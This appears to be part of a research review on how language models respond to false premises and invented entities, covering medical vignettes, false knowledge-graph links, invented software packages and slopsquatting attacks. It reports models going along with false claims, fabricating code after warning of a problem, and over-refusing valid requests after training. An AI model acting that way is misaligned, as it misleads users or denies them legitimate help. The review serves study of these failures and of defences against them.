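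This measure has a stricter definition of failure than the one Omar and colleagues used, so a model could describe Avernex syndrome as a real illness, rank it second and still pass. It also misses the harm done when a model switches to a different diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely adopted the invented disease but changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of those conversations, usually to a condition other than the invented one. Patients who voiced doubt without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one, so the pushback, rather than the invented name, causes much of the effect.

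Most models adopted a suggested disease less often the further it was from the evidence, so the patient history can help a model reject a bad suggestion. But four of the seven open models adopted the invented disease more often than the real, unrelated one. A likely reason is that a model can check the history for a real disease's symptoms and find them missing, whereas an invented disease has no known symptoms to check.

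A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, also led by Omar, gives some support to the idea that the setting matters. The researchers added a false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, and also tested models on health myths from Reddit and on 300 scenarios written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Eyal Klang, a senior author, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that models were most vulnerable to an authoritative tone.

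The researchers varied the phrasing of each case, so their results can show an effect of tone. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of the surrounding text, because the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. A myth from Reddit may be easier to reject because it is well known rather than because it comes without a patient history.

### What a warning changes

Omar and colleagues tested a one-line warning to the model that the case information might be inaccurate. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.

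| Model | Default | With a warning | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 |
| Average of the other five (calculated from the rows above) | about 69% | about 48% | about 20 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 57 |

The warning cut the average error rate by a third, although Klang says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that it cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, but the other five models still accepted the invented detail about half the time.

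GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. The warning contained no medical facts, so GPT-5 can't have learned from it which tests exist. It must already have had some basis for rejecting most of the invented details but didn't use it by default. GPT-OSS showed a similar gap. It denied that invented events existed but readily supplied locations for them.

The warning may instead have made GPT-5 treat everything unfamiliar as doubtful. A matched control could check this by replacing the invented test with a real but rarely used one and giving the model the same warning. The published rates cover only invented details, so a model that also dismissed real but rare findings would score just as well. In a clinic, dismissing a real finding could be as harmful as accepting an invented test like serum neurostatin.

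*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a related problem. Models were asked to write messages that falsely treated a drug's brand name and generic name as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When told in the prompt that it could refuse, it rejected 31. When also told to recall the relevant facts first, it rejected 47 and correctly explained why.

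The combined prompt affected the smaller Llama 3 8B differently. Its refusals without a correct explanation rose from 1 in 50 to 33 in 50, which looks more like general caution than recognition of the error.

Chen and colleagues then trained two models on 300 examples of rejecting such requests and checked whether they still accepted reasonable ones. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. The models explained their refusals, and the researchers consider this a good balance, but a tool that refuses a quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate most doctors. The sample is small, and training may cause more unnecessary refusals than a one-line warning.

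Warnings also help with a different failure, obeying a harmful order. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that short reminders reduced unsafe choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, 19 of which improved. The models chose from prepared options, and the experiment used no invented terms. The relative reduction, about two-fifths, is similar to the average effect on invented details.

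### Which fabrications could affect treatment

Omar and colleagues count an answer that briefly defines Helkand disease the same as one that recommends treatment for it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to separate such errors in orthodontics. They put 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty-five contained something nonexistent, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones or an invented reference attributed to a real author.

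Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination. That figure includes answers to ordinary questions, as well as citations marked as hallucinations when the database search failed for technical reasons. Excluding those unchecked citations lowers it to 74.2%.

Allaf and Ozcan then sorted the errors by what a clinician might do as a result. A made-up treatment protocol could change a patient's care, a made-up device could waste time and money, and a made-up citation makes the advice harder to check. Only 65 responses (13.0%) contained an error that could change care. This sorting resembles a coarse version of the weighting by harm that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose for legal answers.

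The models also differ less when only errors that could change care are counted. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, mainly because Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude gave 3.0. Rates of errors that could change care ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably. With 100 questions, the study had a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference, so the models may still differ in safety.

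Serious errors appeared in 60 of the 225 responses to questions with an invented element, compared with 5 of the 275 responses to other questions. The coding rules produced part of that gap, because an answer could count as describing a made-up protocol only if the question contained something invented.

The audit also includes a rough version of the comparison missing from the vignette study. The invented thing was the subject of 20 questions and a detail in 25 realistic clinical questions.

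| Role of the invented element | Questions | Responses | Responses with an error that could change care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | 20 | 100 | 29 (29%) |
| Detail in a realistic question, all topics | 25 | 125 | 31 (24.8%) |
| Detail: skull measurements and tooth movement | 8 | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Detail: materials and appliances | 9 | 45 | 3 (7%) |
| Detail: cases and landmark studies | 8 | 40 | 0 |

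Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two groups gave almost identical results, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, so it is weak evidence against the distraction explanation. Of the 31 serious errors in realistic questions, 28 came from a single topic. The questions about cases and landmark studies scored zero because their invented elements were citations, people and trials, which the rules never classify as able to change care. A different mix of topics would have changed the average for realistic questions, whatever effect the clinical setting had.

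The 13.0% also depends on which errors Allaf and Ozcan counted as a risk to care. They assigned severity by type of error, and no outside clinician judged how much harm individual answers could do. Including made-up devices raises the figure to 24.8%, and including everything except pure citation errors raises it to 43.6%. There is a good case for including the devices, since an orthodontist who plans treatment around a bracket that doesn't exist may pass over a real one that would have worked.

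## True subjects joined to false facts

The question "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" contains two familiar names, and only the link between them is false. Lennon was born in Liverpool but died in New York. A model can't detect this error from an unfamiliar name, as it might with a made-up blood test.

Questions like this have a true answer, so researchers can check whether a model knows it before asking the false version. They can then distinguish a model that doesn't know where Lennon died from one that knows but goes along with the question anyway. It was hard to tell which of these problems explained GPT-4's errors on questions about court cases that were falsely said to have been overruled.

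### Replacing New York

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *KG-FPQ*, used a knowledge graph to produce about 178,000 questions with false links. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned the true triples into questions, and a program then replaced only the object, for example with Liverpool. This gave a yes-no question, "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?", and an open one, "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which, unlike the first, presupposes that he died there.

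Six false triples were made from each true one by replacing its object. The rules for choosing the new object varied its distance from the subject (whether a chain of up to five links in the graph joins the two). They also varied its association with the old object, that is, whether both belong to the same category, such as cities, or appear in the same relation, such as places where people died.

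The table gives average error rates, in percent, for questions about people. Liverpool and the *Mona Lisa* are examples from the study, and the others illustrate the rules.

| New object | Example | Yes-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to Lennon, same category | Liverpool | 37.0 | 52.4 |
| Connected, different category | Yoko Ono | 24.9 | 43.6 |
| Unconnected, same category | Ulaanbaatar | 23.7 | 43.5 |
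| Unconnected, same relation | Missolonghi, where Byron died | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Unconnected, different relation | Cricket | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Unconnected, different category | The *Mona Lisa* | 14.8 | 34.7 |

The subject and the relation are the same in all six versions, so Lennon's fame can't explain the differences. Changing only the false object more than doubled the error rate on yes-no questions. The range was much wider for GPT-4, which accepted 21.7% of the false links in the Liverpool row and 1.2% of those in the *Mona Lisa* row.

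The averages probably understate how misleading a direct link is. Only 858 of the 4,897 objects in the Liverpool row were one link away from the subject, as Liverpool is, and 1,925 were five links away. In the questions about art, most models made fewer errors as the number of links grew.

Association with the old object had a less consistent effect. On open questions about art, connected objects misled the models about equally often whether they shared the old object's category (52.0%) or not (51.8%). Zhu and colleagues write that a shared category was more misleading than a shared relation for art, and less misleading for people and places, but their averages show the reverse.

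The models made more errors on open questions in every row. The gap remains without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered only the yes-no questions. The other eight models accepted 16.5% of the *Mona Lisa* type of link in yes-no form and 34.7% in open form. This fits the earlier evidence that models object less when a question presupposes the false part. Some of the gap may be grading error, since another model judged the open answers and agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

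To rule out ignorance, the researchers asked the false version of a question only if the model had said yes to the true version in at least two of three tries. A model that says yes to nearly everything would pass this check even if it had learned few of the facts. Baichuan2-13B said yes to 87.0% of the true questions about people, but also to 52.7% of the false ones in the Liverpool row. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, said yes to only 39.5% of the true questions.

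These leanings toward yes or no also weaken the study's conclusion that knowing a subject area well does not protect a model from false links. The models did best on people when the questions were true and on places when they were false. With such strong leanings and only three subject areas, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024. *MultiHoax* (2025), a benchmark of subtler false premises, reports that recent models handle earlier questions of this kind easily. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked somewhat newer models some of the yes-no art questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 83.8% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 92.4%. Every accuracy figure in that comparison is a multiple of 1/105, so the test probably had 105 questions, which would mean the two models differed by nine correct answers.

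A warning that the question might contain a false premise raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 92.4% but lowered Qwen2.5's to 86.7%. Qin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini whether each question contained a false premise. It answered yes for 44.4% of the false links and 26.7% of the true ones. These results look poor partly because the test is somewhat unfair. "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" doesn't assume that he did, so a model can reasonably answer that the question has no false premise and that he didn't die there.

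### Losing a fact the model has

A model's agreement with a true statement is weak evidence that it has learned the fact. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, used a stricter check. They asked two Llama 2 chat models open questions about prizes and films, and kept only the facts that each model got right. They then changed the object of each fact. For example, they replaced Einstein's 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics with the 1920 prize and asked what he had won it for.

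The researchers dropped the film facts that the 13-billion-parameter model missed, so it had answered all the remaining direct questions correctly. On the 4,004 false versions, it scored 24.3%. The score depended heavily on the wording of the question. Two of the four templates gave scores of 52.1% and 42.1%, and the other two gave 2.3% and 0.8%.

However, an answer counted as correct only if it contained the true object, so "Einstein did not win the 1920 prize" would have failed. The 24.3% therefore measures how often the model supplied the right fact, and the model may have rejected the false one more often.

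Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. To measure one head's effect, the researchers ran the model three times:

1. They ran it on the false question and recorded the activity of every head.
2. They ran it again with the false object blanked out, so that "1920" became "XX", and recorded the activity again.
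3. They ran the original question once more, gave one head its activity from the blanked run, and held all the others at their original values.

If the third run made the true answer more probable, that head had been interfering with recall. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had a much larger effect than the rest. The researchers examined two of them closely and found that they attended mainly to neighboring words and little to the subject of the question.

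The intervention was to set the output of these heads to zero at the words of the false object.

| Model | Questions | Heads switched off | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

Switching off randomly chosen heads in the 7B model left its film score almost unchanged, at 46.2%. Heads the researchers found using prize questions worked about as well on films as heads found using film questions. The effect is therefore specific to certain heads, which seem to have the same function across subjects.

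It is less clear that the model now detects the error. With these heads off, less information about "1920" reaches the rest of the network, so the model may answer as if the question had not given a year. It would then mention 1921 from memory and pass. The method also requires someone to mark the false words in advance, so it is a good test of the mechanism but not a practical remedy.

Newer models show related behavior. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), a user says they believe a false claim, then asks the model whether they believe it. All ten models tested gave the claim a larger share of their attention when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This is a correlation, and the task tests whether models track a user's beliefs rather than whether they correct errors.

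*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) is closer to the Lennon case. It tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 false premises, first on their own and then inside a routine request. The model corrected 134 of them only when they appeared on their own. The study of medical vignettes did not make this comparison.

When a question places Lennon's death in Liverpool, the model may have the right city stored, and removing the interference can recover it. But no correct journal exists for an invented paper such as Turing's "Counting Machinery and Memory", so the model has nothing to recover. A technique that repairs false links may therefore do nothing for invented titles, and a good score on KG-FPQ is weak evidence that a model will handle them.

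### Whether fame is to blame

Recognizing a name seems to make a model less likely to abstain, so famous subjects might produce more errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a version of this idea with 2,925 questions about scientists. They searched 9,090 Wikipedia-based profiles for pairs of very similar people. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. One question is about a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten.

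The questions don't contain a false premise, and the model can't abstain. A wrong answer still joins a real person to a false fact, since choosing Einstein implies that he never won the prize.

When the models had only the two names to choose from, their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini's rate may be low partly because it wrote the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

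Like the Llama 2 models, these models often failed to use facts that were available to them. The researchers asked separately about the deciding facts, such as whether each scientist had won the prize. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting made 300 errors, and in 159 of those cases it had answered both of these simpler questions correctly.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a model of how often names and associations occur in training text. If π(name) is the frequency of a name and π(link | name) is how often a particular association comes with it, then in simplified form

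odds of the wrong answer ≳ [π(wrong name) × π(link | wrong name)] / [π(right name) × π(link | right name)]

The formula assumes that the description does not favor either candidate, so it assumes much of the failure from the start. But it usefully separates two possible causes. π(name) roughly measures fame, and π(link | name) measures the strength of a particular association.

In all eight settings, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous candidate, the opposite of what we would expect if fame were the main cause of the errors. The researchers measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each person's Wikipedia article. At high reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. Its error rate was also lower when at least one candidate was in the top 1% for fame, at 5.11% compared with 10.87%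 when neither was. For DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the corresponding rates were 27.8% and 38.4%.

A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including facts that rule them out, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize. When a model got only one of the two simpler facts right, errors were more common if it had missed the fact that excluded the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning had an error rate of 46.0% when it missed that fact and 31.8% when it missed the other one.

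Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations specific to a relation, such as those between scientists and universities or awards. Of the ten questions answered wrongly in all eight settings, five concerned education, three awards and two a role or office. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that fame did not explain the errors. The researchers could not see the training data, so they never measured the associations. Negation could also explain the errors, since the deciding fact is often something that a person did not do. A model that overlooked the "never" in the Einstein question would have no basis for choosing Witten.

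Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born, and measured each answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The medians for GPT-3.5's errors show that this depends on the question.

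| Question | Median popularity of the right answer | Median popularity of GPT-3.5's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 75 | 186 |

The typical wrong director was much more obscure than the right one. Popular wrong answers clearly dominated only for birthplaces, where just 13% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were distinct. The model seems to have fallen back on a few well-known cities, which are sensible guesses for a birthplace, but there is no such obvious default for a director.

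The two studies also measure different things. Ni and colleagues looked mainly at the fame of the answer, whereas the anchor of a hybrid probe is usually in the question. Their data on the question's subject agree with the scientist study. The films GPT-3.5 got right had a median popularity of 22, against 18 for those it got wrong, and songs and players showed the same pattern. A famous subject seems to make an error somewhat less likely, though models sometimes wrongly give a famous object as the answer.

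GPT-3.5 was also more confident in a wrong answer when that answer appeared alongside the subject in more Wikipedia articles, with correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The model can, for example, mistake a film's producer for its director. The correlation was close to zero for birthplaces, where players and cities rarely appear together. The link between association and confidence is similar to the Liverpool effect, although here the model itself chose the false object.

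### Relations that are easy to guess

How often models fabricate answers about nonexistent subjects also depends on the kind of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company. They asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about these subjects and counted any specific answer as fabrication.

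They wanted to know whether fabrication depends on how "linear" a relation is. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, or vector. A relation is linear if one fixed calculation turns the vector of any subject into roughly the vector of its object:

object ≈ *W* × subject + *b*

Here *W* is a table of multipliers and *b* is a list of numbers to add. Both stay the same for every subject in the relation. If the relation between landmarks and countries is linear, the same calculation gives France for the Eiffel Tower and Italy for the Colosseum. This kind of calculation doesn't work well for companies and their chief executives, because little about a company indicates who runs it.

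Lu and colleagues fitted *W* and *b* to real examples and tested them on other real examples. The linearity score is how much more closely, on average, the calculated vector matches the direction of the true object's vector than the subject's vector does. The table shows three relations, each with an answer a model fabricated.

| Relation | Linearity | Invented subject | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
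| Company to chief executive | 0.62 | Dalete Systems | Golan Vekstein |
| Star to constellation | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 | Scorpius |
| Landmark to country | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall | United States |

Models fabricated answers more often for relations that were more linear. The correlation between linearity and fabrication rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, so linearity accounts for about a third to 70% of the variation among relations. The proposed explanation is that the fixed calculation still produces a result when the subject is invented. For Tedoso Hall, that result is close to some country, so the model can give a plausible answer. For Dalete Systems, the result isn't usable, so the model is more likely to decline.

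Results for real subjects fit this account. On linear relations, the models' answers were right more often, and their wrong answers were more often the right type of thing, such as a real company when asked who made a product. The same structure may therefore help a model answer questions about real subjects but mislead it about invented ones.

The study doesn't show that linearity causes fabrication, because the researchers did not alter the calculation inside a model and check whether its answers changed. Linear relations also tend to have fewer likely answers, which could explain the fabrication instead, since a model can guess a continent more easily than a surname. Linearity still predicted fabrication after most of the statistical adjustments for this, but not clearly after adjusting for the effective number of possible answers (*p* = 0.09). Fifteen relations are too few to separate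 the two explanations.

Fabrication rates depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B fabricated answers to 87.1% of the questions when told to reply with a single short phrase, 27.2% without that instruction, and none when told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. Where enough fabrication remained to measure, it was still more common for the more linear relations.

These results apply directly to many hybrid probes. When a model is asked which journal published an invented paper attributed to Turing, the journal is a property of the paper, which doesn't exist. An easily guessed relation could therefore lead the model to fabricate an answer, whoever the named author is.

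A comparison between anchored and unanchored probes must therefore ask for the same relation in both. Suppose a researcher asks which country an invented Smithsonian museum is in, and who runs Dalete Systems. If a model fabricates more on the museum, the real institution might be responsible, but so might the relation, because countries are easier to guess than chief executives. Asking for the country of both the museum and Tedoso Hall would make the relation the same, but the museum's country would still be easier to guess because "Smithsonian" suggests the United States. Asking who directs each of them would be a better test, because the Smithsonian's name suggests no particular person.

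## Invented packages and invented parts of real software libraries

Software is convenient for comparing how a model responds to a request that names an invented package with how it responds to one that names an invented part of a real library, because anyone can check whether either exists. Libraries are collections of ready-made code, which programmers usually download as packages from a public registry. The registry lists every package, and a library's documentation lists its functions.

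*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) uses a set of 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil. Some involve invented packages or invented parts of real libraries, and others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as compression that shrinks every file without losing information. The right response is to refuse or point out the problem.

Another 91 requests are matched controls. Each is an impossible request edited as little as possible to make it solvable. For example, one impossible request names `rand_constant_time`, an invented package for the programming language Rust, and its control names the real package `subtle`.

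The researchers put all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models hallucinated in 2,472 of 4,590 responses to impossible requests (54%) and in 70 of 1,547 responses to controls (4.5%). In an earlier version of the study, none of the twelve models refused any controls, so general caution does not explain their refusals of impossible requests. Controls naming real but rarely used packages would be a harder test, since Gemma refused questions about obscure real athletes about as often as questions about invented ones.

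### Code written after a warning

Dasu and colleagues separate hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what the code relies on. It could fix a sorting program that skips the last item, so that error is an ordinary bug. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, an invented part of the real library torchtext, is a hallucination because the program won't work until someone replaces the import.

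A response still counts as a hallucination if the model gives a warning and then writes the code. In one case, a model explained that a data structure was mathematically impossible and then supplied an implementation. Of the 2,542 hallucinated responses, 468 (18%) were of this kind. The rule makes sense for software, because a hurried programmer may copy the code and ignore the warning. It also makes the rates higher than in a test that accepts any expression of doubt. If these responses didn't count as hallucinations, the rate for impossible requests would fall from 54% to about 44%.

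Models gave warnings less often when they used a nonexistent function or package than when the code was valid but they made a false claim about it. Based on the published percentages, they warned in roughly one in eight hallucinations of the first kind and about one in four of the second.

The scoring is more lenient about silent substitution. If a request misspells a real package's name and the model uses the correct package without saying so, the response doesn't count as a hallucination. Models fabricated on 14% of these requests. Dasu and colleagues write that the models caught the misspelling in the other 86%, though some of those responses may have corrected the name silently. Most users would be happy with a silent correction, but it doesn't show that the model would object to an invented name with no obvious correction.

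A Claude model made the main judgments. In the earlier version of the study, it agreed with human labels on 82% of 138 test items, so small differences between rates are not very informative.

### An invented package and an invented header

One request in the benchmark concerns `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package for npm, the main JavaScript registry. Another concerns `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h`, a nonexistent header in OpenSSL, a real, widely used encryption library. A header is a file that declares functions a C program can call. The header request is a hybrid probe with OpenSSL as the anchor, while the package request is closer to a wholly invented one.

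The table gives fabrication rates, in percent, for each type of invented item.

| Invented item | All 17 models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94 | 87 |
| Rust packages | 87 | 84 |
| C headers | 76 | 68 |
| Go modules | 63 | 50 |
| PyPI modules (Python) | 63 | 50 |
| Java APIs | 33 | 15 |

Models fabricated more about npm packages than about C headers, which could mean that they reject invented parts more easily when the library is real.

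However, parts of the package names are real. `dotenv-vault` is a real npm package, so `dotenv-vault-lite` sounds like a smaller edition of it. `serde_ultra`, an invented Rust package, takes its name from Serde, a real, very popular library for converting data into formats such as JSON. When asked to use `serde_ultra`, DeepCoder 14B gave instructions to install it and then call `serde_json::to_string()`, which it described as part of the package. That function is real, but it belongs to a separate package, `serde_json`. The model used part of a real package to describe an invented one, much as other models used real airports to describe the invented Delta crash.

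The Python examples also include a hybrid, `numpy.quantum`, which is an invented part of NumPy, a real library for numerical work. The table therefore doesn't neatly separate items with an anchor from items without one.

The header's name contains another clue that it is invented. RSA encryption is secure only because factoring very large numbers is slow, so a header for factoring RSA keys quickly should look suspicious to a model that has learned how RSA works. A small edition of a configuration tool would not be unusual. If models rejected the header more readily than the tool, the reason could be the header's supposed function rather than any knowledge of OpenSSL's contents.

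There are only twelve npm requests and ten Rust package requests, but the high rates don't come from just one or two unusually misleading requests. Ten of the npm requests and six of the Rust ones each misled at least 16 of the 17 models.

### Testing the closed-inventory explanation

Models may find invented items easier to reject when the real items form a closed list. If so, an invented part of a small, well-documented library should mislead them less often than an invented npm package, since anyone can add to npm at any time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts npm at about 4.2 million names and PyPI, the Python registry, at 857,000. The closed-list explanation fits the top and bottom of the table, since official documentation lists Java's standard classes in one place. It would also fit the Japanese bar exam study, where the rate of false citations was lower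 for laws than for precedents.

The results in the middle of the table don't fit the pattern. The developers of a C library decide which headers it has, yet models fabricated more about invented headers than about Python modules. They also fabricated more about Rust packages than about Python packages, although Rust has the smaller registry.

Ruby is another counterexample. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, gave eight small models prompts that contained fabricated package names. The share of recommended packages that didn't exist was up to 45 percentage points higher than with ordinary prompts. Ruby consistently had the highest share of the four languages, at 80.9% to 95.2%, even though the researchers had chosen Ruby and Rust because their registries were smaller and easier to verify.

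OpenSSL may be too large to count as a closed inventory in practice. *Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025), a study of C libraries, counts 5,282 functions in OpenSSL and 49 in xxHash. OpenSSL has far fewer headers than functions, but a model would still have to learn the whole list of headers to be sure that a given header was not on it. A question about an invented fiftieth function in xxHash would be a better test.

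Models do sometimes invent entries for very short lists, though. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model updating Android code to replace an old audio method, `setAudioStreamType`. The new method needs a description of the sound, and the model used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist. Android's public documentation lists only five content types: unknown, speech, music, movie and sonification. The model probably combined the prefix of the real constants with "stream" from the old method. The example shows that a short public list doesn't prevent invention, but because nobody had planted the false name, it doesn't show that the model would have accepted one from someone else.

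A library's releases form another complete list, because the registry records each one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, cite an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations that models had helped to make, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions were hallucinated. This is a fairly clean example of a real library with an invented part, but the task is hard for a model working from memory, because someone upgrading a package usually wants a recent version, which may have come out after the model's training data ends.

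A complete list helps only if the model has learned it. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports a small test at Huawei with four older models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the models invented 12.75% of API calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the company's own project code. The project code also had a definite set of functions, but the models had little or no chance to learn them.

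The same problem arises within public libraries. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested models on real but rarely used functions of cloud services. CodeGemma 7B wrote an invalid call 87.6% of the time, and 53.9% of those calls used a function that didn't exist, so it invented a function in about 47% of all attempts. StarCoder2 15B did so in about 42%. Both models are old and small, but the results show that a model can recognize a service without having learned its rarer functions.

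Dasu and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that models are most reliable in the ecosystems that appear most in their training data. That is hard to reconcile with npm's position at the top of the table, since JavaScript is among the most widely used programming languages. An April 2026 test by Churilov, which gave five models ordinary programming questions with no planted names, makes it even less likely. Nonexistent packages made up 1.7% to 2.9% of JavaScript package mentions and 4.4% to 6.0% of Python ones. Every model did better in JavaScript, the reverse of the order for planted names.

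Churilov's explanation is that models have learned npm's simple naming style better than Python's mixture of styles. That simple style might also make models less likely to doubt a planted npm name, because it looks like thousands of real ones. This would explain both results, but the two studies used different models and nobody has tested the idea directly.

These comparisons change the programming language and the task along with the anchor, so they can't show whether a closed inventory helps. In a cleaner test that keeps the language and task fixed, a researcher could ask for a Rust program that converts data to JSON with the invented package `serde_ultra`, and then for the same program with an invented function of the real package `serde_json`. A real but obscure function of `serde_json` would serve as the matched control.

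### Larger models and routine requests

Larger models improved much more on mathematical impossibilities than on invented software. From the smallest models to the largest, the fabrication rate fell from 84% to 32% for theoretical impossibilities and from 88% to 61% for nonexistent entities.

A likely reason is that people write about proven impossibilities. Textbooks explain why no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and a larger model can learn this result and apply it to a disguised version of the problem. Hardly anyone writes that an invented package such as `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't exist. Someone could also have published a package with that name after the model's training data ends, whereas a proven impossibility can't later become possible.

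The average for nonexistent entities combines very different rates. Even the largest models fabricated on 87% of npm requests and 84% of Rust package requests, but on only 15% of Java requests. The Java result is the best evidence for the closed-inventory explanation, since larger models may have learned more of Java's official documentation. C headers are again the exception, at 68%.

The largest models also differ from the smallest in age and training, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The earlier version of the study tested two models of the same size, built from closely related base models. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, fabricated on 69% of impossible requests, and the ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fabricated on 37%. On PHANTOMBENCH's invented events, fabrication rose again in the largest Qwen 3 model.

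Better models were more likely to give a warning before writing the code. In the earlier version, warnings accompanied 4% of hallucinations from the two oldest models and 43% from the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues infer that models learn to detect impossible requests before they learn to refuse them. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that any single model went through these stages. But it suggests, as GPT-OSS's answers about invented events did, that models sometimes fabricate after detecting the problem.

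The wording of a request also mattered. Dasu and colleagues framed each impossible request in one of ten ways, such as a task from a team leader or a question from a learner.

| Framing | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Modernizing a service | 63% |
| Task from a team leader | 56% |
| Urgent deadline | 52% |
| Quick casual question | 44% |
| Question from someone learning the language | 43% |

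The gap between the documentation framing and the two question framings was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 34. The interval is wide because each request appeared in only one framing, so each rate is based on 21 to 32 requests. The framings stayed in the same order after the researchers adjusted for request type.

This differs from the earlier comparisons between direct and loaded questions because "How do I use `serde_ultra`?" and "Write an example that uses `serde_ultra`" equally presuppose that the package exists. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models defer to a request when it sounds as if someone has already approved the work. Another possibility is that models can correct the mistake while explaining something in answer to a question, but are expected to produce finished code when writing documentation. Pressure alone doesn't explain the gap, because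 the prompts with a deadline or a team leader's request produced intermediate results.

Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Eleven requests misled all 17 models and ten misled none. A hybrid benchmark with only a few requests of each type could therefore give very different results if it used different names.

### Checking names against a registry

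An invented package can become a security problem. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends `securehashlib`, a name that resembles Python's real module `hashlib`. An attacker who sees the recommendation can publish a package under that name that appears to protect passwords but steals them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov found that outsiders registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Attackers can also target users of several models at once, because all five models Churilov tested had invented the same 104 names.

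Dasu and colleagues recommend having a coding tool check each package against the live registry before using it. This would catch `dotenv-vault-lite`, but not a real package that is wrong for the task. One model in their study recommended `pywfm` for reading files from an oscilloscope. That name would pass a simple check because it is in the Python registry, but it belongs to an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

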